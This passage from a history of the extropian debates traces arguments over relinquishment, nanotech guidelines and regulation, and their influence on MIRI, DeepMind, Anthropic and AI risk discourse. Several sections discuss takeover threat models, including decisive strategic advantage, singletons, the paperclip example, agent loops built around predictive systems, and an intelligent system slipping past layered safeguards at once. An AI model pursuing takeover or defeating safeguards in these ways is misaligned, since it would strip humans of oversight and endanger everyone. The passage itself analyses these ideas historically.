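Kurzweil's position was closer to Joy's. He often defended Joy against critics who thought these technologies were impossible, and agreed that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a germ more destructive than an atomic bomb. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that he and Joy disagreed about how much to give up. Kaczynski wanted to give up all modern technology, and Joy wanted to give up whole fields of it. Kurzweil wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out only particular dangerous designs.

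He had two main objections to broader bans. First, nanotechnology results from thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, so a government could not close it like a single project, and any country or company that abandoned such work would be committing "economic suicide". Second, if governments banned it anyway, research would continue underground without ethics or regulation, and terrorists might become the only experts.

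To show how much the good and bad uses of technology depend on each other, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's observation that modern medicine needs progress in chemistry, physics and computing. The observation is also a problem for Kurzweil, because if people cannot separate the good parts of technology from the bad, narrow bans will fail along with broad ones. He needed to show that the two are inseparable in whole fields but separable in particular designs.

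His best example was Merkle's "broadcast architecture". A living cell carries instructions for copying itself in its DNA. Merkle proposed nanomachines that carry no such instructions and have to receive them from a secure central computer, so they would stop copying if the broadcasts stopped. Linksvayer was doubtful after hearing Merkle describe it at Stanford. He pointed out that machines controlled by broadcasts will have security flaws, so somebody could send them bad instructions. The design would prevent many accidents but give an attacker one very valuable target.

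Kurzweil also took some comfort from computer viruses. People had once feared that they would destroy computer networks, but he estimated that they did damage worth less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected a much stronger response to anything that could kill people. However, programmers learned to fight computer viruses through thousands of attacks and could restore infected machines from backups, while defenders against a deadly replicator might have no chance to practise.

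Narrow relinquishment would not be enough by itself, so Kurzweil added regulators, police surveillance and new defensive technologies. His programme might therefore intrude on private life almost as much as Joy's. In a comment printed in *Wired* and quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Vinge suspected that any relinquishment that needs "nonrelinquished enforcement" is a bad idea. If inspectors need nanotechnology to detect illegal nanotechnology, the government keeps a technology that everyone else has had to give up.

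MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anybody could choose what to give up. In an excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he said that people still cannot tell whether cars have been good or bad for society. His warning is fair for ordinary side effects, but less persuasive for a machine whose only distinctive feature is that it can copy itself in the wild, because people can see that danger without foreseeing all the machine's effects.

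### What the Foresight guidelines would forbid

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, was already trying to turn narrow relinquishment into rules. Drexler, Merkle and ten others drafted guidelines for nanotechnology at a workshop in Monterey in February 1999, a year before Joy's essay. Joy joined a discussion of version 3.6 of the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The institute published version 3.7 for public comment.

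| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | Artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment |
| Discouraged | Evolution inside self-copying manufacturing systems, and mutation outside sealed laboratories |
| Recommended safeguards | Dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that nature lacks, dependence on broadcast instructions, built-in expiry dates, and records of all copying |
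| Restricted where possible | Access to the means of molecular manufacturing, which would go only to developers who accept the guidelines |
| Unrestricted | Finished products, unless they threaten global security |

One rule in the guidelines is meant to keep replicators from evolving. When a bacterium copies its DNA with a small error, the copy often still works, and occasionally it works better. Under the rule, designers would encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles all of it, and the faulty copy fails instead of becoming a new variety. Kurzweil wanted to go further and ban physical replicators that carry their own instructions.

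The drafters' model was the American rules on recombinant DNA from the 1970s, under which private researchers had continued to submit their plans for review voluntarily. The drafters hoped nanotechnologists would regulate themselves in the same way, and that later versions of their draft would be specific enough for governments to enforce through surprise inspections and heavy penalties. They endorsed no treaty and argued that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01% who ignored it.

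How well a ban works depends on how much remains to be discovered. Suppose that 50,000 researchers would have developed a technology together. A ban that stops 99.99% of them leaves five, who could not do the work of the other 49,995 in any useful time. If the designs already exist, five people might be enough to build it. Bans therefore work best before anybody knows how to build the dangerous technology, but that is also when it is hardest to persuade people that they need one.

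Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, strengthened the case for the one outright prohibition, on free-living replicators. By then Drexler and others had concluded that factories could make almost anything with specialised machines that were fixed in place and inert once removed. If industry doesn't need free-living replicators, it loses very little by giving them up. Jacobstein admitted that terrorists might still design one, though with considerable difficulty, so he wanted defences as well. He also accepted that skilled attackers could turn such defences against what they protected, much as Joy had feared.

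### The biological weapons precedent

Joy's main reason for hope was that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. President Nixon announced the decision in 1969, and an international convention banned the weapons in 1972. Joy explained that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards, so the country was safer if it never developed them.

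The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay.

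This history weakens Joy's case for worldwide relinquishment more than his case for the American decision. The United States could benefit whether or not the Soviets were honest, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and avoided producing new germ weapons that somebody might have stolen or copied. But Joy wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of everyone's hands, and the precedent doesn't show that this is possible. If a programme that large could stay hidden for years, a small laboratory would be much easier to hide.

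Joy proposed a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in July 2001, partly to protect its companies' commercial secrets. Joy had correctly identified the conflict between verification and commercial secrecy as a critical issue. The conflict would be more severe for AI and nanotechnology, which have far more commercial uses than pathogens such as anthrax.

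Joy also drew a lesson from the atomic bomb. Robert Oppenheimer had joined the project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, yet the work continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, since the first test was soon to take place. If he was right, removing a competitor may not be enough to stop the work, and Vinge's 1993 argument from competition leaves out part of the problem.

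### Public regulation

James Hughes preferred ordinary regulation to either giving up research or leaving it to the market. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, he argued that people should be free to change their own bodies and minds, and that governments should make the technologies safe and available to everyone. He supported safety rules but opposed bans, and wanted public funding for research, health insurance that covered enhancement, and incomes for people who lost their jobs to machines. In a later paper, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, he discussed Joy's proposal and called instead for a worldwide system to regulate genetic, molecular and information technologies.

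Hibbard recommended both papers and wanted similar rules for intelligent machines. In 2005 he wrote that humanity must exercise "collective, democratic control" over the technology of mind, and in 2006 he complained that a conference on the Singularity should have included someone in favour of "regulating, but not banning, AI". He thought the social and political dangers of AI were more serious than the technical ones. From 2015 he campaigned for developers to be open about their systems, because he feared a small elite would use AI to manipulate everyone else.

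Many extropians objected to the state itself. In their view, officials know less about a new technology than its developers do, and get the blame for accidents but not for cures that arrive late. They also thought that anyone who wanted to rule would want control of a regulator with power over the most important technology in the world. Max More thought that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. In 2004 he proposed a "proactionary principle", which would protect the freedom to innovate and put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions.

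Libertarians often prefer liability to regulation. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, even if it took care, so it has a reason to be careful even when no inspector is checking. Joy mentioned the idea at Stanford, but in a note to his essay he gave the main objection, from a paper by David Forrest, that no developer could pay for the destruction of all life on Earth.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion considers a project with a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million, and it will go ahead for any profit above that. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount that insurers can pay. Forrest noted that if developers had to bear the full cost of the risk, they should never develop nanotechnology. For the largest risks,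 liability therefore either deters too little or works as a ban, which leaves regulation as the main alternative.

Democratic regulation may also fail to produce the policy its supporters want. Hughes hoped that voters would choose safe enhancement for everyone. But Smith had expected a powerful majority to side with Joy, and the letters to *Wired* gave that prediction some support. A government that answered to that majority might ban the enhancement Hughes wanted it to provide.

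One country's regulations would not bind other countries, so Hughes proposed global regulation, which requires rival states to accept inspectors and give up possible advantages. Companies also have strong reasons to resist, and these have grown with AI revenues since Kurzweil warned of economic suicide. A company that held back alone would lose customers now and the money to buy computing power later, so it has good reason to want any limits to bind its competitors too.

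## What later work on superintelligence risk took from the debate

The mailing lists brought together people who later ran research institutes, wrote widely read books and advised rich donors, though before 2002 the lists changed no government's policy and no large company's plans. The lists' influence is easiest to establish where an organisation continued under a new name, or where somebody said at the time where an idea came from. A later writer who repeats an extropian argument may have found it elsewhere, because several of these arguments were older than the lists.

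### From the lists to research institutes

The Singularity Institute still exists, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By then it had dropped its plan to build a seed AI and was studying how anyone could make one safe. It published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a collection of blog posts in which the two men resumed their argument of 1998. The book lists Yudkowsky as a research fellow at MIRI and Hanson as a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

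Bostrom directed the Oxford institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, the political theorists Bell and Taillandier describe it as a key hub for academic work on human enhancement and philanthropy, extensively funded by the technology industry. Sandberg worked there for most of that time, and Drexler joined later. The institute employed several people to study questions they had argued about by e-mail in the 1990s.

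The discussion also moved to blogs. In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky became the main writers of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias, which the Oxford institute sponsored. Yudkowsky's posts there drew a larger audience than SL4 ever had, and in 2009 they became the core of a separate site, LessWrong. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, a popular history in seven parts, traces the rationalist community around LessWrong, cryptocurrencies, effective altruism and the present debate about AI risk to a single mailing list. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The same people do appear at the beginning and end of Evans's history, but effective altruism also grew, independently of the extropians, out of philosophers' arguments about global poverty and attempts to measure which charities save the most lives.

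Participants can overstate the connection too. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More wrote that most of current transhumanism grew from the extropians, and named Bostrom and Yudkowsky as participants, which the archives confirm. He also wrote that Finney and several other extropians created Bitcoin. Finney received the first Bitcoin payment, but nobody has established who invented the currency.

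An argument in the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on a blog critical of transhumanism, shows how the institute's supporters were changing their aims. One commenter, whom others called "Utilitarian", agreed that no ordinary project could build an AI, because talented computer scientists had failed so often. He hoped instead that published research would persuade future corporate or military projects to take safety into account, and that people more intelligent than Kurzweil, Bostrom or Yudkowsky would examine the problem. He avoided the words "transhumanist" and "Singularitarian" outside such discussions because they had too many unwanted associations.

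Another commenter, jimf, thought this sounded like a cult. He recalled that in about 2004 somebody on SL4 had blamed himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and that nobody on the list had found this odd. "Utilitarian" agreed that the chance of such an accident had been close to zero. By 2007 at least one supporter wanted to influence whoever eventually built AI, which is roughly what the institutes later did.

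### Funders and the founders of DeepMind

The best first-hand evidence of influence on a donor is a May 2011 conversation between Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that he considered this by far its most important contribution. He put the probability that an AI disaster would kill everyone "in double digits" and compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, who cannot wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Tallinn later invested in DeepMind and Anthropic and helped found two organisations concerned with existential risk.

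Karnofsky was much less impressed. He compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet, and said he saw few of the technical accomplishments he would expect. He also questioned whether a powerful AI had to act at all. A program might only predict and report the results of different actions, much as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car.

Tallinn answered that such a machine would be unstable even if it did not have the goal of improving itself. Somebody could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly asked for the best next step towards a goal and carried it out. Karnofsky thought that no reasonable person would be tempted to do this. Tallinn's forecast has proved better, because companies now sell AI agents that work in much this way. Karnofsky's better point was that a person using the machine to gain control of the world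 was a greater worry than a machine with goals of its own.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, also took part in the call. He doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were clear enough concepts to apply to whatever happened. When Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off. He therefore knew the institute's ideas by 2011 but had not accepted them. Five years later he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated several old worries, such as machines that maximize a reward without doing what their designers intended, as experiments that engineers could run. It acknowledged MIRI's earlier work and described it as more philosophical.

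The link to DeepMind is harder to verify. *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence* (McGill 2025), a post on a personal blog, repeats the usual claims that Yudkowsky inspired one of the company's founders to pursue superintelligence and introduced the founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who had been funding Yudkowsky since 2005. According to the post, Thiel then committed $2.25 million after meeting Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg in 2010. All of this is second-hand. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave it some support in February 2023 when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, but Altman could speak with authority only about OpenAI.

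Legg knew this community. Wikipedia's *Shane Legg* cites a questionnaire on the risks of AI that he answered for LessWrong in June 2011. But by then he had already written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, and he has traced his early forecasts to reading Kurzweil. If the story of the introduction is true, it shows that Yudkowsky helped Legg find money for an ambition he already had, but not that Yudkowsky gave him the idea.

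Larger sums came later, through effective altruism. Bell and Taillandier report that philanthropists who drew on Bostrom's arguments helped direct more than $300 million to AI safety after 2015. They cite Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose leaders included Karnofsky, who had by then been persuaded that AI was a serious risk.

### The argument about speed resumes in 2008

In 1998 Hanson had argued that progress in AI comes from many small insights, while Yudkowsky had expected a few large ones to be enough. Hanson returned to the question on Overcoming Bias in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool. Its engineers choose a set of tools that improve one another, keep every improvement secret, and use each generation of tools to design the next, until their costs are low enough to take over most industries at once. Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that such loops of improvement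 exist. Hanson wrote that they usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed the growth of the world economy. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

Hanson then used the engineer Douglas Engelbart's work as a historical test. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had recognised the most powerful invention of the century early, knew in detail what to do with it, and led skilled people for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing the software of 2008 would have prevented this. He argued that most tools need both a main idea and thousands of small improvements from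 a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's answer depended on what he called "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes its own structure. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's computers helped his researchers write and share documents, but left their brains as they were. An AI that redesigned itself would improve the thing doing the research. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea and did not see why AIs should build on earlier successes more than teams of people with tools do.

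Engelbart's failure is good evidence that an early lead in understanding does not become a lead in power. It is weaker evidence about a machine that replaces the researchers, because his team still worked at the speed of human thought.

In 1998 Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly argued about how fast intelligence would grow. The most useful result of their 2008 exchange was to add the question of whether growth would be "local", with one project leaving everyone else behind, or "global", with the whole economy speeding up together. Hanson listed about fifteen conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, and Yudkowsky suggested more.

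| Condition | Proposed by | Effect on the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier wins make later wins easier | Hanson | Larger |
| Quality depends on a few crucial design choices | Hanson | Larger |
| Competitors have very different designs | Yudkowsky | Larger |
| Output quickly improves the competitor itself | Yudkowsky | Larger |
| Information leaks between competitors | Hanson | Smaller |
| Competitors need supplies from one another | Hanson | Smaller |
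| Competitors share the same values | Yudkowsky | Smaller, because they share more information |

Adding competitors to a race makes it less likely that one project dominates its closest rival, but it leaves most of the field further behind the leader. Suppose, as an illustration, that the competitors' results follow a bell curve. With two competitors, the better one leads by 1.13 standard deviations on average. With ten, the best leads the second by only 0.54 but is 1.54 above the mean.

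Hanson thought it reassuring that major advances had come to be shared more widely over time. In his account, early life eliminated every other form of life on Earth, but farming and industry spread to many societies, mainly because information leaked more easily. So far the AI industry has been closer to what he described, with companies copying one another's methods, hiring one another's staff and releasing comparable systems within months of one another. His sympathy for Cyc, a project that filled a database with hand-written common-sense knowledge, looks less justified, because the systems that succeeded learned from data instead.

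The book covers all the old subjects, in chapters with titles such as "Singletons Rule OK", "Emulations Go Foom" and "Total Nano Domination". It ends with a technical report from 2013 in which Yudkowsky tried to replace his earlier illustrations with the economic question of how much further improvement a mind gains from investing its abilities in improving itself. Cunningham and his co-authors were asking a measurable version of that question in 2026.

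### Ideas that lasted and ideas that faded

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought much of the lists' vocabulary to a general audience. It divided takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast, examined whether the leading project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and form a singleton, and devoted several chapters to giving a machine the right goals. The influence is explicit where the book discusses Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition by name.

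The idea of a singleton became more respectable after the debate. In 1998 Bostrom presented it to people who disliked any central power. According to Bell and Taillandier, he suggested in 2014 that a superintelligence could act as a kind of "Leviathan", enforcing treaties between states in the interests of everyone who had a say in building it. By 2019 he was arguing that some capacity for strong global governance might be necessary because the "semi-anarchic" world order left civilisation open to destruction by new inventions. Bell and Taillandier see this as a form of technocratic rule by an enlightened and eventually nonhuman elite. The libertarian complaint has also survived, and they cite Goertzel, who called it "AI vanguardism" in 2015.

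Yudkowsky's "Friendliness" became the "value alignment problem", or simply alignment, and many researchers who have never read the lists now work on it. Its best-known example is a machine that turns everything into paperclips. According to Mindplex, both Sandberg and Yudkowsky said at an online discussion in January 2026 that they might have invented the example. Bostrom had used a similar example, a maker of park benches, in his 1998 comment on Vinge, and he was writing about paperclips by 2003. Because so much of the talk went unrecorded, it may be impossible to name one inventor.

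The idea that the order in which technologies are developed matters has lasted too. In 2000, Yudkowsky and Leitl were comparing AI with nanotechnology and uploading. People now apply the idea mostly within AI, asking whether methods of controlling and understanding AI systems can advance faster than the systems' abilities.

Nanotechnology lost its place in the argument because it did not arrive. Yudkowsky had based his deadline on it, and it was his main reason for hurrying. Later writers treat it mainly as something a superintelligence might invent, and no longer as a separate danger that AI has to come before. Uploading faded more slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical study of brain emulation in 2008, and Hanson published a book about an economy of uploads in 2016. In 2011 Tallinn still thought that a group of uploaded scientists might cause a hard takeoff. After that, progress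 in machine learning made it much less plausible that engineers would copy a brain before they could build a capable AI.

The belief that a superintelligence would naturally do good has disappeared from most of this work. Bostrom had never held it, and Yudkowsky gave it up between 2000 and 2004. Some transhumanists still hold it, as the discussion of 2026 showed.

### Four of the participants in 2026

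On 9 January 2026 More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online. The account in Mindplex is by a writer who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". He does not always say who made each argument, and he says little about Sandberg's position.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. It would need only another use for people's atoms, and would not have to hate anyone. Engineers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They never write down its goals, and they cannot yet interpret most of the numbers. Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project because it assumed that designers could understand the machine they built.

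Yudkowsky has moved close to the position of Leitl, his old opponent, whose threat to destroy dangerous laboratories he had criticised in 2000. In 2026 he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He said he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if that meant a conventional war. The reasoning is the same as Leitl's, though a treaty between governments has a legitimacy that one man's threat lacked.

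Max More's views had changed much less. He stressed the deaths from ageing that AI might help to prevent, as he had in his reply to Joy. Others recommended a "technological immune system" of defences such as vaccines, as Moravec had in 2000, or wanted people to enhance their own brains. Yudkowsky doubted that enhancement would avert the danger.

The participants also disagreed about how much safety is enough. Yudkowsky's opponents preferred engineers' Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect safeguards each stop some of the failures that the others miss. If three safeguards each stop 90% of failures, one failure in a thousand gets through when they work independently, but one in ten gets through when all three miss the same failures. Independence is a fair assumption for many accidents, but a poor one for the case Yudkowsky had in mind, an intelligent system that looks for a way past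 every safeguard at once. For less capable systems, his opponents have the stronger argument.

The Mindplex writer answered that people are black boxes to one another and still manage to live together. Vita-More made a similar remark about the group: "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades. We're not aligned." But people have similar brains and roughly similar strength, so no one person can overpower the rest. Yudkowsky's argument is about a mind that is built differently from ours and isn't limited to human strength.

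### Concern about AI before and outside the lists

People might have paid attention to the danger even without the extropians. Fiction had long described it. Bostrom points to the Jewish legends of the golem, an artificial servant that sometimes turned on its maker, and to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot" and ended with the robots destroying humanity.

Scientists took up the idea as soon as there were computers. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not continue as before. They used the word "singularity" but were discussing accelerating technology in general,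 not machine intelligence. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closest to the later alignment problem. He warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He compared such machines to magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what somebody asks for. Yudkowsky's story of the AI that loves its parents illustrates the same difficulty, four decades after Wiener described it. Stuart Russell, a leading academic AI researcher, often quotes Wiener when he explains the problem. Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded in the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995.

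Academic interest after 2000 is less clearly independent of the debate. In 2008 and 2009 a panel of the main American association for AI research considered the long-term future of the field, partly because talk of a Singularity had reached the public. Its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion. By 2023 many prominent researchers had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety lists Norvig and the panel's organiser, Eric Horvitz, among the signatories. The list is evidence of how far the concern had spread, but not of where each person got it. Some were probably responding to rapid progress in their own laboratories, and others to Bostrom's book.

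However, neither Wiener and Turing nor their students founded a research programme on the problem. The people from the lists kept working on it through decades when most AI researchers thought it absurd. There is better evidence that they influenced later work through this persistence, a vocabulary and a few institutions than that they invented the idea.

### Critical histories

Several scholars ask what else later work inherited from the debate. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier examines how transhumanist pictures of the posthuman range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. She finds libertarian, liberal and conservative versions, and includes among them the effort to reduce existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive in the long term. Her later article with Bell contrasts the politics of More, who wanted to escape from states altogether,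 with those of Bostrom, who wanted states and companies to coordinate. Bostrom's version therefore leaves the existing order largely in place.

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, makes a sharper claim in a draft chapter about effective altruism. He describes a strategy of recasting transhumanist optimism as a concern with preventing catastrophe, while its supporters went on advocating the same technologies. People who warned about AI did fund and found companies that build it, which needs explaining. But the lists carried both hopes and warnings from the start, often from the same person. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a war fought with nanotechnology, in 2000 Leitl feared extinction by AI, and in 2002 Bostrom wrote about existential risks, all before effective altruism had a name or any money to give.

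The most widely discussed criticism comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, whose 2024 paper describes what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. According to the summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, rich supporters, religious-style hopes of paradise and fears of doom, and roots in early twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig, calls the ideologies "a central reason"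 why OpenAI and DeepMind pursue that goal.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on where the ideas came from. Engineers need to know what a system is for in order to test it, so nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined systems instead. They add that talk of extinction lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for harm they do now, including exploiting workers and damaging the environment.

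In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan concedes that the label captures something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate it, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Outsiders who miss these assumptions will find the two men's argument baffling. But Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and most of their disagreement with Torres is about facts. For example, anyone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will give it priority, whatever they think about the far future.

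Transhumanism's link to eugenics is real but less direct than the label suggests. Bell and Taillandier trace modern transhumanism to British socialists of the 1920s, including the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. He supported some selective breeding but attacked mainstream eugenicists for using outdated biology to justify racial and class inequality. The idea of an intelligence explosion reached the extropians separately, through Good and Vinge. Even a discreditable origin would not show whether the argument is sound.

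Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky supports the claim that ideology drove the founding of OpenAI. But Chinese technology companies with no known connection to the extropians now compete to build similar systems, and the prospect of profit is enough to explain why. Ideology may have helped start the race when few investors were interested, but it is less necessary for explaining why the race continues.

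The science writer Adam Becker broadened the criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that the futures promised by technology billionaires, including superintelligence, space colonies and endless growth, rest on poor science and give the billionaires a moral excuse to gather power and neglect present problems. The extropians' record on nanotechnology supports his suspicion of confident timetables, but their record on AI supports it less, because machines have since done many things that sceptics in the 1990s thought very remote. Becker's political criticism could be right even if superintelligence is built, because a small group that built it would have more power to abuse than one that failed.
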